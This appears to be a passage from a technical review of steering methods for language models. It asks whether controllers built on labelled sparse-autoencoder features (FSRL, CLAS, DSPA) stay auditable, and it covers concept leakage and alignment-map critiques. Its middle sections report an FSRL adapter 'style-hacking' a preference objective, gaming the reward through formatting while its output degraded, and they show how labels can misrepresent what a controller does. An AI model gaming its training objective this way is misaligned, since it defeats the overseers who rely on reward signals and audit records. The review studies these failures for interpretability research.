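Both activations started with the same amount of formality, 1, but one received a push six times as large, entirely because their first numbers differed. The label "formality" doesn't describe that first number. If it tracked the length of the customer's message, long messages would get more formal answers. A record of the direction and the coefficients 0.2 and 1.2 would be accurate but wouldn't reveal this. To discover it, someone would have to work out what $w$ responds to.

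The $-1$ in $c$ also cancels the activation's original formality, so the second number after steering is always $0.5h_1 + 0.2$, where $h_1$ is the first number. The edit overwrites the old value, and is in fact a rank-1 LoReFT edit with $R = (0, 1)$, $W = (0.5, 0)$ and $b = 0.2$. When $d$ has length one, CLAS can learn either to add to the amount of a concept or to replace it, depending on the training data.

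LoRA follows the same pattern from one step further back. At rank 1, a corrected weight matrix applied to its input $z$ gives

$$(W + \beta a^\top)\,z = Wz + (a \cdot z)\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ and $a$ are trained vectors. If $W$ is the last matrix in a layer, whose output goes straight into the residual stream, LoRA adds the write direction $\beta$ with the coefficient $a \cdot z$. There is no constant term, and the read direction looks at the layer's internal values instead of the residual stream. Hsu and colleagues attached LoRA at exactly this point so that the comparison with CLAS would be fair.

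### FSRL as a LoRA that changes with the input

Ferrao and colleagues argue for a similar link between LoRA and their SAE adapter, aiming to show that steering through a fixed dictionary is expressive enough to imitate ordinary fine-tuning. Their proof uses the simpler formula, $h' = h + Dv$, and relies on the thresholding function being piecewise linear.

Take one activation and note which features get past their thresholds. For nearby activations the same features stay active, and as long as that holds, $v$ changes linearly with $h$. Let $M$ be a matrix that keeps the active features and zeroes the rest. Within that region, the steered activation is

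$$h' = (I + D M W_a)\,h + e$$

where $e$ is a constant vector. Suppose the next thing the model does is multiply by a weight matrix $W$. Then

$$W h' = (W + W D M W_a)\,h + W e$$

So steering the activation has the same effect on this product as adding $\Delta W = W D M W_a$ to the weights and a constant to the result. The rank of $\Delta W$ can't exceed the number of active features, since $M$ zeroes all the others. The smaller Gemma adapter has 95 active features on an average token, so it would correspond to a LoRA of rank at most 95.

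Ferrao and colleagues conclude from this that FSRL updates are a subset of LoRA updates, so theorems about what LoRA can represent also apply to them. Their assumptions weaken that conclusion. A real LoRA has one correction $\Delta W$ for all inputs, but here $M$, and therefore $\Delta W$, changes whenever a different set of features becomes active. The proof also assumes a network without residual connections. In an actual transformer, the steered activation passes through the residual stream as well as through $W$, and a change to $W$ alone can't reproduce that. Finally, the algebra leaves out the step that stops feature activations from going negative. The proof therefore supports a more modest claim, that at any given token, an edit written entirely in labelled features can change the next matrix's output in the same way as an unlabelled change to its weights.

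### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on the first three audit questions. The last column counts only parameters trained by gradient descent, so it excludes thresholds found by search and directions computed beforehand.

| Design | What does each direction mean? | When does it act, and how strongly? | Why this choice? | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | What its contrast texts show | On or off, at a fixed strength | The input resembled a labelled condition | None |
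| DSAS | Same as the fixed vector it scales | Between zero and full strength, per token and layer | A classifier rated the activation as similar to unwanted texts | 1 per dimension plus 1, at each layer |
| GAPS | A varying part of a labelled direction | On or off for each dimension | Statistics of that dimension in two sets of texts | None beyond the gate it builds on |
| CLAS | What its probe data show | Any positive or negative strength, per token and layer | It made example completions likelier | 131,104 for Llama-3.1-8B |
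| CRL | An SAE label | One feature per token, at a fixed strength | It tended to earn reward in training | About 43 million for Gemma-2-2B |
| FSRL | SAE labels, dozens at a time | Any positive or negative strength, per token | It lowered a preference loss | About 151 million for Gemma-2-2B |
| SteerVLM | No stored direction; two prompts describe the aim | Per dimension, token and layer | It made example answers likelier | 0.14% of the model's size |
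| HyperSteer | No stored direction; one prompt describes the aim | A generated vector, added at every token | It made example outputs likelier | Up to 20 transformer blocks |
| LoReFT, DiReFT | No label | Any strength, at chosen prompt tokens | It made example outputs likelier | 0.031% of LLaMA-7B |
| LoRA | No label | Any strength, at every token | It made example outputs likelier | 0.826% of LLaMA-7B |

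## The view that labelled directions keep a trained controller auditable

FSRL's adapter has far too many trained parameters for anyone to explain one at a time. Ferrao and colleagues still call the method transparent because the adapter, whatever happens inside it, can act on the language model only by turning labelled features up or down, and an auditor can observe those changes.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

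1. Training leaves the language model's weights frozen, so every change in its behaviour starts with the controller's edits.
2. The controller can edit activations only along directions that already have labels.
3. An auditor can log each edit, and can switch it off to see what difference it makes.
4. So an auditor can read what the controller has learned, and can check that reading by experiment.

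Hsu and colleagues argue that CLAS keeps steering interpretable because it learns only how much of a known direction to apply. Cho and colleagues make a similar argument for CRL, a quite different controller, which they limit to one feature per token so that they can trace each intervention to a single feature.

The first premise is true by construction, and it has the practical benefit that deleting the controller restores the original model exactly. The second premise restricts the controller less than it seems to. The smaller Gemma model's dictionary has about 28 times as many directions as an activation has dimensions, and together they span the whole space. An adapter that used enough of them at once could make almost any edit, and every component of that edit would have a label. FSRL stays readable mainly because its sparsity penalty keeps the average number of steered features below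 100 per token in both the 2-billion-parameter (2B) and 9B models.

### The case for a fixed vocabulary

Preference training normally changes a model's weights so that it favours answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. To learn what the training changed inside the model, researchers compare the model before and after, which they call model diffing. But a dictionary of features built for the original model may fit the retrained one badly, so they may need a new dictionary and new labels, and then have to work out which new features correspond to which old ones.

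FSRL avoids this because the model never changes. Ferrao and colleagues argue that one good dictionary, once trained and labelled, can be used for any number of audits, because an adapter can be trained on any differentiable objective. The audits also take little time and money. Training the smaller adapter for one pass over the data took about 50 minutes on a single GPU, and sorting its features into categories cost around 20 dollars.

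They also concede that an adapter restricted to existing features can't reveal concepts that ordinary training would have created. There is some evidence that ordinary training does create such concepts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, to compare models before and after several kinds of preference training. Most of the original features survived every method, but the trained models also had features of their own, and some of these helped separate preferred answers from rejected ones. FSRL can show how training would use the concepts a model already has, but an auditor still needs model diffing, which is this kind of before-and-after comparison, to find new ones.

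### What FSRL learned from preference data

Ferrao and colleagues used the SimPO training objective to train their adapters at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection widely used for preference training. In the version they chose, a Llama 3 model had written the answers, and ArmoRM, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer), had ranked them.

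The adapter worked by that measure, lowering the smaller model's loss on held-out preference pairs from 6.99 to 2.58. The best fixed vector at the same layer, computed from the difference between preferred and rejected answers in the SAE's dictionary, reached only 5.39, so adding one constant vector couldn't reproduce what the adapter had learned.

Ferrao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V3, read the text label of every feature and judge separately whether it was related to alignment (such as ethics, honesty, flattery, harm or refusal) and whether it was related to style (punctuation, capitals, lists, headings, code formatting, length or tone). The share of style features rose by about 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, while the share of alignment features fell by 44% and 54% respectively.

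Counting features doesn't show which ones matter, since an adapter might steer a feature often and to no effect. So Ferrao and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they switched off the adapter's edits to one category and measured how far the preference loss rose:

$$\text{loss per feature} = \frac{L_{\text{category off}} - L_{\text{all on}}}{\text{number of features in the category}}$$

In the 2B model, the loss per style feature was about 37 times the loss per alignment feature. In the 9B model, the ratio was about 6, or 4.83 by the figure used in the paper's sensitivity analysis. Switching off both categories together often did more harm than the sum of the two separate losses. The categories therefore interact, and testing one at a time doesn't fully separate their effects.

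Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned "style-hacking", meaning that it lowered the loss by adjusting presentation, which is a proxy for quality in the preference data, and made much less use of concepts such as honesty. Labelled features are supposed to make this kind of finding possible. A LoRA trained on the same data would have no labelled features to count or switch off, although their proof suggests that its edits could have much the same effect at any one token.

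They then used the finding to change the training. They trained new adapters that could not touch any feature classed as style:

| Model | Adapter | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 2.58 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Style masked | 3.90 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Standard | 2.46 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20% |
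| Gemma-2-9B | Style masked | 2.62 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57% |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the tested model's answers with a reference model's, here with a correction for answer length.

Masking style raised the 2B model's TruthfulQA score by four points, which fits the idea that the standard adapter had reduced truthfulness in favour of presentation. The 9B model gained 0.72 points, which could easily be noise, since the reported uncertainty on the 2B model's standard score is 1.67.

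The losses in the table also limit the claim that style features were necessary. Without these features, the 2B adapter still reduced the loss from 6.99 to 3.90, about 70% of the standard adapter's improvement. Using style features was the easiest way to reduce the loss, but the adapter could also reduce it with other features.

### What the training did to the models

Before steering, the 9B model scored 75.73 on GSM8K and won 34.71% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. With the standard adapter, it solved none of the mathematics problems and won 0.20% of comparisons. Masking the style features recovered about a sixth of the lost win rate. The 2B model's win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98%.

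When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the smaller steered model began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers" and went on with invented names, stray symbols and fragments of Korean or Japanese. These failures hardly affect the TruthfulQA score because the version used here is multiple choice. It measures the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers, so a model that can no longer write coherent sentences can still score 62.

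Ferrao and colleagues published the most strongly steered features for that prompt and two others, on the names of US states and on music of the 1920s. The top five were the same for all three prompts. Their labels concerned legal proceedings, the starts of documents, mathematical notation, the structure of technical documents, and punctuation around speech. An auditor could usefully learn from these that the adapter was doing nearly the same thing whatever the question. But none of the labels mentions spaces between words, and it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted from them that the spaces would disappear.

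Many kinds of preference training include a penalty that keeps the model's output close to what it was before training. SimPO omits this penalty and relies on a low learning rate instead. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without the penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extreme values and overwrote the content of the text. Lowering the learning rate did not noticeably help.

### Whether the finding carries over to ordinary training

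Ordinary SimPO training doesn't have this effect on the same model. *SimPO* (2024) explains that Princeton NLP, the research group behind the method, used it to retrain all the weights of Gemma-2-9B on answers ranked by the same reward model. According to the group's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the GSM score rose from 87.4 to 88.0. These scores aren't directly comparable with the FSRL ones because the judge and the training answers were different. Still, ordinary SimPO improved the model that FSRL training ruined, so whatever the FSRL adapter learned can't be quite what ordinary SimPO teaches.

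Ferrao and colleagues answer that FSRL is a tool for diagnosing how the pressure of preference training appears in a model's features, and they don't offer the steered model for use. On this reading, the collapse is part of the diagnosis. A model that could barely write scored better on the objective, so the objective was flawed, and the features show where the adapter exploited it.

That answer supports a claim about the objective, because the adapter shows that a low loss can coincide with terrible text. It gives weaker support to a claim about other training methods with the same objective, since each may reach a low loss differently. An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached almost the same loss, 2.60, but scored 44.05 on GSM8K, compared with 7.05 for the final version. The earlier version could push feature activations below zero, used a different dictionary that turned out to have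 no labels, and steered 360 features per token instead of 95. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but the final version was both easier to audit and more badly damaged. If two FSRL adapters differ this much at nearly the same loss, an FSRL adapter and full retraining could differ more.

The claim about style has better support from work that doesn't involve a steered model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to audit preference data. They trained a small dictionary of 32 features on the differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each feature. They discarded descriptions that failed a test on held-out pairs and measured how well the remaining features predicted which answer won. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists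 and bold raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19%, with length held constant. In another dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48%. Across the datasets, a preference for structured formatting was one of only two consistent patterns.

Votes on a French site show a similar pattern. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) put the association between bold text and votes at +27% alone and +19% after adjusting for four other kinds of formatting. For lists, the association fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. These features tend to appear together, so the paper cautions against treating either figure as the contribution of one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar preferences in reward models, which can favour bullet points even where prose would suit the question better and can treat jargon as a mark of quality.

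Preference data also favour substance. Movva and colleagues' other consistent finding was a preference for direct, on-topic answers, with an effect of 36% in one dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request hurt an answer more (31%) than formatting helped it (19%). *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found features for ethical considerations and mathematical reasoning among those associated with human approval, though these were examples chosen for illustration. An adapter that neglects such concepts can't be responding to everything in preference data.

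Training also does not always amplify the preferences in its data. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the same kind of pairs as SimPO. In its data, annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length. DPO made the answers 96 tokens longer, but it changed how often they used Markdown by less than the variation between training runs. Adding a length penalty at its published strength shortened the answers to 138 tokens and raised Markdown use to 70%, above DPO's level. The data's style bias could therefore be exploited, but whether a model did so depended on the training method and on what else that method allowed. Finding out whether ordinary SimPO exploits such a bias would require looking inside an ordinary SimPO model. Ferrao and colleagues call the comparison with model diffing a crucial next step.

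### A second audit with a different answer

Steering labelled features towards human preferences does not necessarily damage a model. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) also starts from UltraFeedback but trains no controller. It uses simple averages to build a large table linking features active in a prompt to features that are more common in the preferred or the rejected answers to such prompts. For each new prompt, DSPA looks up the 16 features most associated with rejected answers and weakens them at the tokens where they are already active.

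On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations, from 4.39 to 5.02. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within a point, and AlpacaEval fell from 21.12 to 20.00. Much of the difference from FSRL probably arises because DSPA can only turn down features that are already active. The table of averages is also easier to explain than an adapter with millions of trained parameters.

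The audit, however, found that 34 of the 50 features most strongly marked for weakening concerned discourse, such as polite openings, hedges and transitions, compared with 15 in a random sample of 50. Only one of the marked features concerned structure, compared with six in the random sample. Wedgwood and colleagues contrast this with FSRL, which relied on formatting.

Both audits can be right. DSPA edits the 9B model at layer 39 and FSRL at layer 12, and the two projects started from differently trained versions of Gemma. They also used different categories. Ferrao and colleagues counted markers of formal or informal tone as style, so some of what one project calls discourse might be style in the other. Both found that features related to honesty or safety played a small part. But an auditor who asked what a model learns from this preference data would get the answer "formatting" from one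 audit and "conversational manner" from the other. The answer depends partly on the layer, the dictionary and the categories the auditor chose.

A feature's label can also depend on the version of the dictionary. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a public SAE further to suit their data. Their labelling model then described feature 10776, the second most strongly marked for weakening, as "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities". In the public version, the feature with the same number had a label about hedging and expressions of uncertainty. The extra training may have changed what the feature responds to, so both labels may be accurate. But labels, the expensive part of the fixed vocabulary, have to be redone whenever somebody improves the dictionary.

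Wedgwood and colleagues hold a more modest version of the view. They say that anyone can record which features DSPA edited and at which tokens, but that this record doesn't guarantee a reliable meaning for every feature or a complete causal explanation of the text.

### The labels and the sorting

The FSRL findings pass through two language models. The first wrote the feature labels, which Ferrao and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, a public database, without any score for their accuracy. The second, DeepSeek V3, sorted those labels into categories. To check the sorting, one of the authors read 300 labels for each model and category and sorted them by hand, without seeing DeepSeek's answers:

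| Model | Category | Person said yes | DeepSeek said yes | Both said yes | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Alignment | 51 | 49 | 27 | 0.448 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Style | 94 | 74 | 69 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alignment | 38 | 51 | 27 | 0.548 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Style | 67 | 28 | 23 | 0.461 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement is good only for style features in the smaller model. In both models, the person disagreed with DeepSeek about nearly half of the features it called alignment-related.

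Ferrao and colleagues tested how much these errors could matter. They assumed the worst for their own conclusion, that every feature wrongly included in a category had contributed nothing to its effect. Removing these features from the count raises the loss per feature more for alignment, where there were more mistakes. With 55.1% of the alignment labels correct and 93.2% of the style labels, the smaller model's ratio becomes

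$$36.78 \times \frac{0.551}{0.932} \approx 21.7$$

For the 9B model, the ratio falls from 4.83 to 3.11. So errors of this kind don't overturn the finding.

The calculation leaves out features that DeepSeek missed, and in the 9B model DeepSeek missed 44 of the 67 features that the person called style. The adapter trained with style "masked" could therefore still use perhaps two-thirds of the style features. Its access to these features may be why masking raised its loss only from 2.46 to 2.62, and makes the small recovery in AlpacaEval hard to interpret.

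Ferrao and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two models, that style features are central to the smaller one and marginal to the larger. On three benchmarks, features classed as style carried 46% to 53% of all feature activation in the 2B model and 16% to 21% in the 9B model. But DeepSeek had classified about a quarter of the sampled features as style for the 2B model and under a tenth for the 9B model, so one would expect a gap of about this size from the classification alone. The category also probably contains a good deal besides style, since it accounts for about half of the 2B model's feature activation even on mathematics problems.

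The check by hand also could not detect a wrong label, since the person and DeepSeek read the same text. Other work suggests that wrong labels are common enough to worry about. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) steered with a feature labelled as mentions of tennis and got text about other sports. It also found several features in one layer with almost identical labels, so an auditor could not tell them apart. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable their features were and how well they worked for steering. The correlation disappeared among the features that steered best.

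An auditor who read the individual edits instead of relying on the categories would face about 28,500 entries for a 300-token reply, at 95 steered features per token. Ferrao and colleagues found that the adapter used a few features far more than the rest, many of which it steered only occasionally. Reading the top ten is practical, and for the smaller model these were mostly about punctuation, code and document structure. In the 9B model, the top ten included medical statistics, proper nouns and account verification, and the preference for style is much harder to see. Ferrao and colleagues therefore base their argument on totals by category, so the auditor still has to rely on DeepSeek's sorting.

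Their paper ends with a table comparing families of methods, which rates the interpretability of FSRL and other feature-based steering as high and that of LoRA as low. The ratings are based on the kind of object each method edits, not on experiments. Fixed steering vectors computed from contrasting texts also get a low rating, because they act on activations without going through an SAE. By this standard, the formality vector in the customer-service example is opaque, and so are the probe directions that Hsu and colleagues regard as the interpretable part of CLAS. People who agree that labelled directions make a controller auditable can still disagree about which directions have a meaningful label.

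## The view that training the controller makes the intervention opaque again

Even if every direction has the right label, a trained controller still determines which directions to add and how much of each, with no record of why. On this view, training moves the opaque part from the model's weights into the controller, and the labels make this hard to notice. Most arguments for this view come from research on other systems, such as image classifiers that predict through named concepts. Some apply to steering almost unchanged, but others are much weaker there.

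### Labelled features can spell out any edit

FSRL's edits have the form $h' = h + Dv$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. To make any edit $\Delta$ at all, for instance the change that an unlabelled LoRA would make, choose $v$ like this:

$$v = D^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}\Delta$$

$$h + Dv \;=\; h + DD^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}\Delta \;=\; h + \Delta$$

The inverse exists because the directions span the space. So the rule that a controller may use only labelled directions doesn't exclude any edit. (FSRL's ban on negative feature activations does exclude some, but that has nothing to do with labels.)

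Suppose activations have two dimensions, with $(1, 0)$ labelled "formality" and $(0, 1)$ labelled "length". Suppose also that the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ makes replies sarcastic, but nobody has found or labelled it. If training rewards sarcasm, the controller can add this direction, and the intervention record will show $-0.6$ of formality and $0.8$ of length. The record is accurate, but an auditor who reads it will expect longer and less formal replies.

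The record also isn't unique. If we add a third direction to the dictionary, $(0.6, 0.8)$, labelled "politeness", the same edit can also be described as one unit of politeness minus 1.2 units of formality. The smaller Gemma model's dictionary has far more directions than dimensions, so every edit has infinitely many such descriptions.

The best reply is that CRL adds only one feature per token instead of combining the whole dictionary, so each edit must lie along one of about 16,000 directions. If sarcasm isn't among them, CRL can't add it in a single edit. The labels are informative again because the record of which feature was added rules out other edits at that token.

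FSRL is in between, with 95 features on an average token. If those 95 features were fixed in advance, they could reproduce on average only about 4% of a random edit, measured by squared length (95 of 2,304 dimensions). But the adapter picks a new set for each token, from about $10^{309}$ possible sets. Multiplying that number by the chance that any one set does well shows that even the best 95 features can almost never reproduce more than about 55% of a random edit. Sparsity therefore does restrict the adapter, because it can reproduce almost no edits exactly. Most of its remaining freedom is in the choice of features, which training determines.

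Sparsity also makes the record nearly unique. Two different records of 95 features can describe exactly the same edit only if some set of at most 190 directions in the dictionary is linearly dependent. But if a dictionary has several features with almost the same direction, a controller can swap one for another, which changes the record but barely changes the edit.

None of this applies to CLAS or DSAS, which scale one known direction at each layer. If their interventions are opaque, it must be because of the coefficients.

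### Concept values that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier in two parts. Given a photograph of a bird, a concept encoder estimates whether the bird has black wings, a hooked beak and so on. A label predictor then names the species from those estimates alone. The appeal is much the same as that of labelled steering directions, because a person can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

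In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues used a deliberately absurd test, ParityMNIST, to show that concept values can contain much more information than their names indicate. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the test and repeats it. The model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The experimenters remove every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts is always 0. A label predictor that receives only zeros has to guess, and should be right half the time. Mahinpei and colleagues' model was right about 69% of the time.

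The concept encoder outputs probabilities that are never exactly zero. They vary slightly with the shape of the digit in each image, and the label predictor learns to use this variation. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the concept values to 0 or 1, accuracy in their version fell from 67.3% to 50.5%.

They also built a simpler dataset of points in a plane, which shows the mechanism. The points form four groups. The concept is easy to learn but tells the label predictor nothing about the target. Suppose the concept encoder uses only a point's vertical position and converts it to a probability with the usual $\sigma$ function:

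| Centre of group | True concept | Target | Concept value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The rounded values are perfectly accurate but don't help predict the target. The unrounded values distinguish all four groups, so a label predictor can learn that 0.12 and 0.73 go with target 0, and 0.27 and 0.88 with target 1. In the actual experiment, where the points scatter around these centres, accuracy was 85.6% with unrounded values and 49.5% with rounded ones.

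This is leakage, and rounding may not always remove it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that Mahinpei and colleagues found a weaker form even with values of 0 and 1. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each concept's part of the representation to predict that concept but doesn't prevent that part from encoding other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire input. They propose adding a penalty for information in that part that the concept doesn't account for.

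### Measuring the leak

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ give about the target $y$ when the true concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about $y$. To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their prediction errors. In ParityMNIST the true concepts are always zero, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% implies that the predicted concepts removed at least 0.11 bits of that uncertainty, all of which is leakage. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the actual leakage, though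 a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use two scores to measure leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The concepts-task score rises when a learned concept is more informative about the target than the true concept is, and the interconcept score rises when it is too informative about other concepts. In one example, a model learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one of them is true. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the values of the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. The scores predicted well how much models improved when a person corrected their concepts. The causes of leakage they list include an incomplete set of concepts, concept representations with too much capacity, and too little supervision of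 the concepts in training.

CLAS meets the last of these conditions in full, since nothing in its training ties the coefficient to the concept.

### A defence of leakage, and an answer to it

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against treating leakage as a defect that should always be removed. Real concept lists are incomplete, and if "has scales" is missing, a model without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles, however well it predicts the other concepts. On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the leaked information includes whatever the concepts miss about the target. *Localisation* means that the information each concept carries about the target is in a known component, so a person can change it without destroying the rest.

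The experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts, and a model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the labelled ones. Training penalised wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values. This model identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model built to prevent leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. The two models also relied on much the same concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights in their label predictors were the same, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models with different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

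Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model looks no less interpretable by the field's own measures, and that claims to the contrary are unfalsifiable until someone defines "interpretable". The paper extends the argument to steering. If an SAE feature represents a single concept, steering with it is a case of benign leakage, because the concept is localised and the rest of the activation keeps its other information.

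A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions aren't enough. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a wrong concept makes the prediction worse by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the correction changes the concept but not the leaked values. For example, if a model often mistakes brown wings for red ones, its label predictor may have learned to compensate using the leaked values. When someone corrects "red" to "brown", the compensation remains and pushes the prediction towards the wrong species.

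They also distinguish correcting every concept from correcting only a few, as a busy person would. The training penalty from the earlier paper reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. A further penalty on any correction that increases the error did much better.

Partial corrections are probably the more relevant case for an auditor of steering. An auditor who objects to one entry in an intervention record will want to turn down that entry and leave the others alone. But if the controller learned its coefficients together, the others may include adjustments for that entry. The interactions between feature categories in the FSRL ablations suggest that this happens.

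### Whether steering coefficients leak

In a bottleneck model, the label predictor learns to decode the concept values, so 0.27 can come to mean something different from 0.12. A steered model's later layers are frozen, so they can't learn a new code, and a coefficient of 4.1 will differ in its effect from 4.0 only as far as those layers already respond to the difference. This is the best reply to the leakage argument, and it rules out the arbitrary codes that a bottleneck model can develop.

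Even when the model's layers are frozen, the controller can learn to use effects of a direction that its label doesn't mention. Training passes the error signal back through the frozen layers and adjusts the controller towards whichever coefficients reduce the error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that different tokens reach their peak probability at different coefficients, so a controller could learn to pick the strength of "formality" that favours a particular word. One direction at one layer leaves little room for this, since in any given context a single coefficient can only move the output along a single curve. A controller with dozens of features has far more room.

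CLAS also has something closer to a trained label predictor, because its gates at different layers train together. The gate at layer 20 takes as input an activation that already includes what the gate at layer 5 added, so training could turn the amount added at layer 5 into a signal for layer 20. The architecture allows this, but that is no evidence that it happens. Gurgurov and colleagues found that gates work better together when they train together, which is consistent with such a signal but also with ordinary mutual adjustment. FSRL acts at only one layer, so its edit to one token can influence its later edits only through the text the model writes.

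Bottleneck values and steering coefficients also serve different purposes. The value of "black wings" in a bottleneck model is meant to indicate whether the bird has black wings, and it is misleading if it reflects anything else. A steering coefficient for formality sets how much formality to add, and it still correctly gives the amount added even if it depends on the length of the customer's message. The leakage measures would flag such a coefficient, but they would also flag the response to context that engineers want from CLAS. DSAS is more like a bottleneck model because its gate value is meant to be the probability that the text is unwanted, so information about anything else does count as leakage. CAST makes a single on-or-off decision for each reply, which leaves almost no room for leakage.

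The defence of leakage is also harder to test when it is applied to steering. Espinosa Zarlenga can test a model by setting its concepts to their true values, because people have labelled the photographs. No one knows the true amount of formality to add to the 40th token of a reply, so steering has no direct counterpart to this test.

Leakage is therefore a weak objection to the record of what a controller did, but it is a good objection to reading the coefficients as reasons, since a larger formality coefficient doesn't mean that the reply needed more formality.

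### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A trained component can also produce results that its users attribute to the model. The clearest evidence of this comes from research on methods for explaining networks.

Consider the prompt "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave the keys to". A good language model continues with "Anna". A researcher might suspect that it does so with a simple algorithm, which notes whether the first-named or the second-named person is giving, and then outputs the other name. To test this, the researcher looks for the part of the activation that holds the note, and swaps it between prompts:

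1. Run the model on the Anna and Ben prompt, where the second-named person gives.
2. Run it on "Carl and Dana went out. Carl gave the keys to", where the first-named person gives.
3. Copy the suspected part of the activation from the Carl and Dana run into the Anna and Ben run, and let the model finish.

With its note switched to "first-named", the algorithm would output "Ben". If the model also outputs "Ben", the swap counts as a match. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model and the altered algorithm agree.

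The note may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. The map is an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the note. The researcher swaps those coordinates and then applies the map in reverse. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which are in effect rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They prove that some map will then align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

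- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Every possible output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if an activation still identifies the whole input, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's answer and then select an activation that produces it. A perfect score is therefore not evidence of how the network itself arrives at its answers.

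The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but experiments found the same problem in models that can't. Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. On the names task, these maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps tracked the model's ability more closely and came near a perfect score only in the fully trained model, although they too sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

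The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss anything the network stores nonlinearly, while one who allows more can find whatever algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution. They do report one useful limit, since the map failed when the test prompts contained names that were absent from the training prompts.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised this worry about probes in 2019, before alignment maps existed. A probe that predicts parts of speech may have found something in the network, or it may have learned the task itself. They proposed a control task, which keeps the same inputs but gives them arbitrary labels that the network can't have learned. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its success on the real ones is poor evidence about the network.

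### From explaining a model to acting on it

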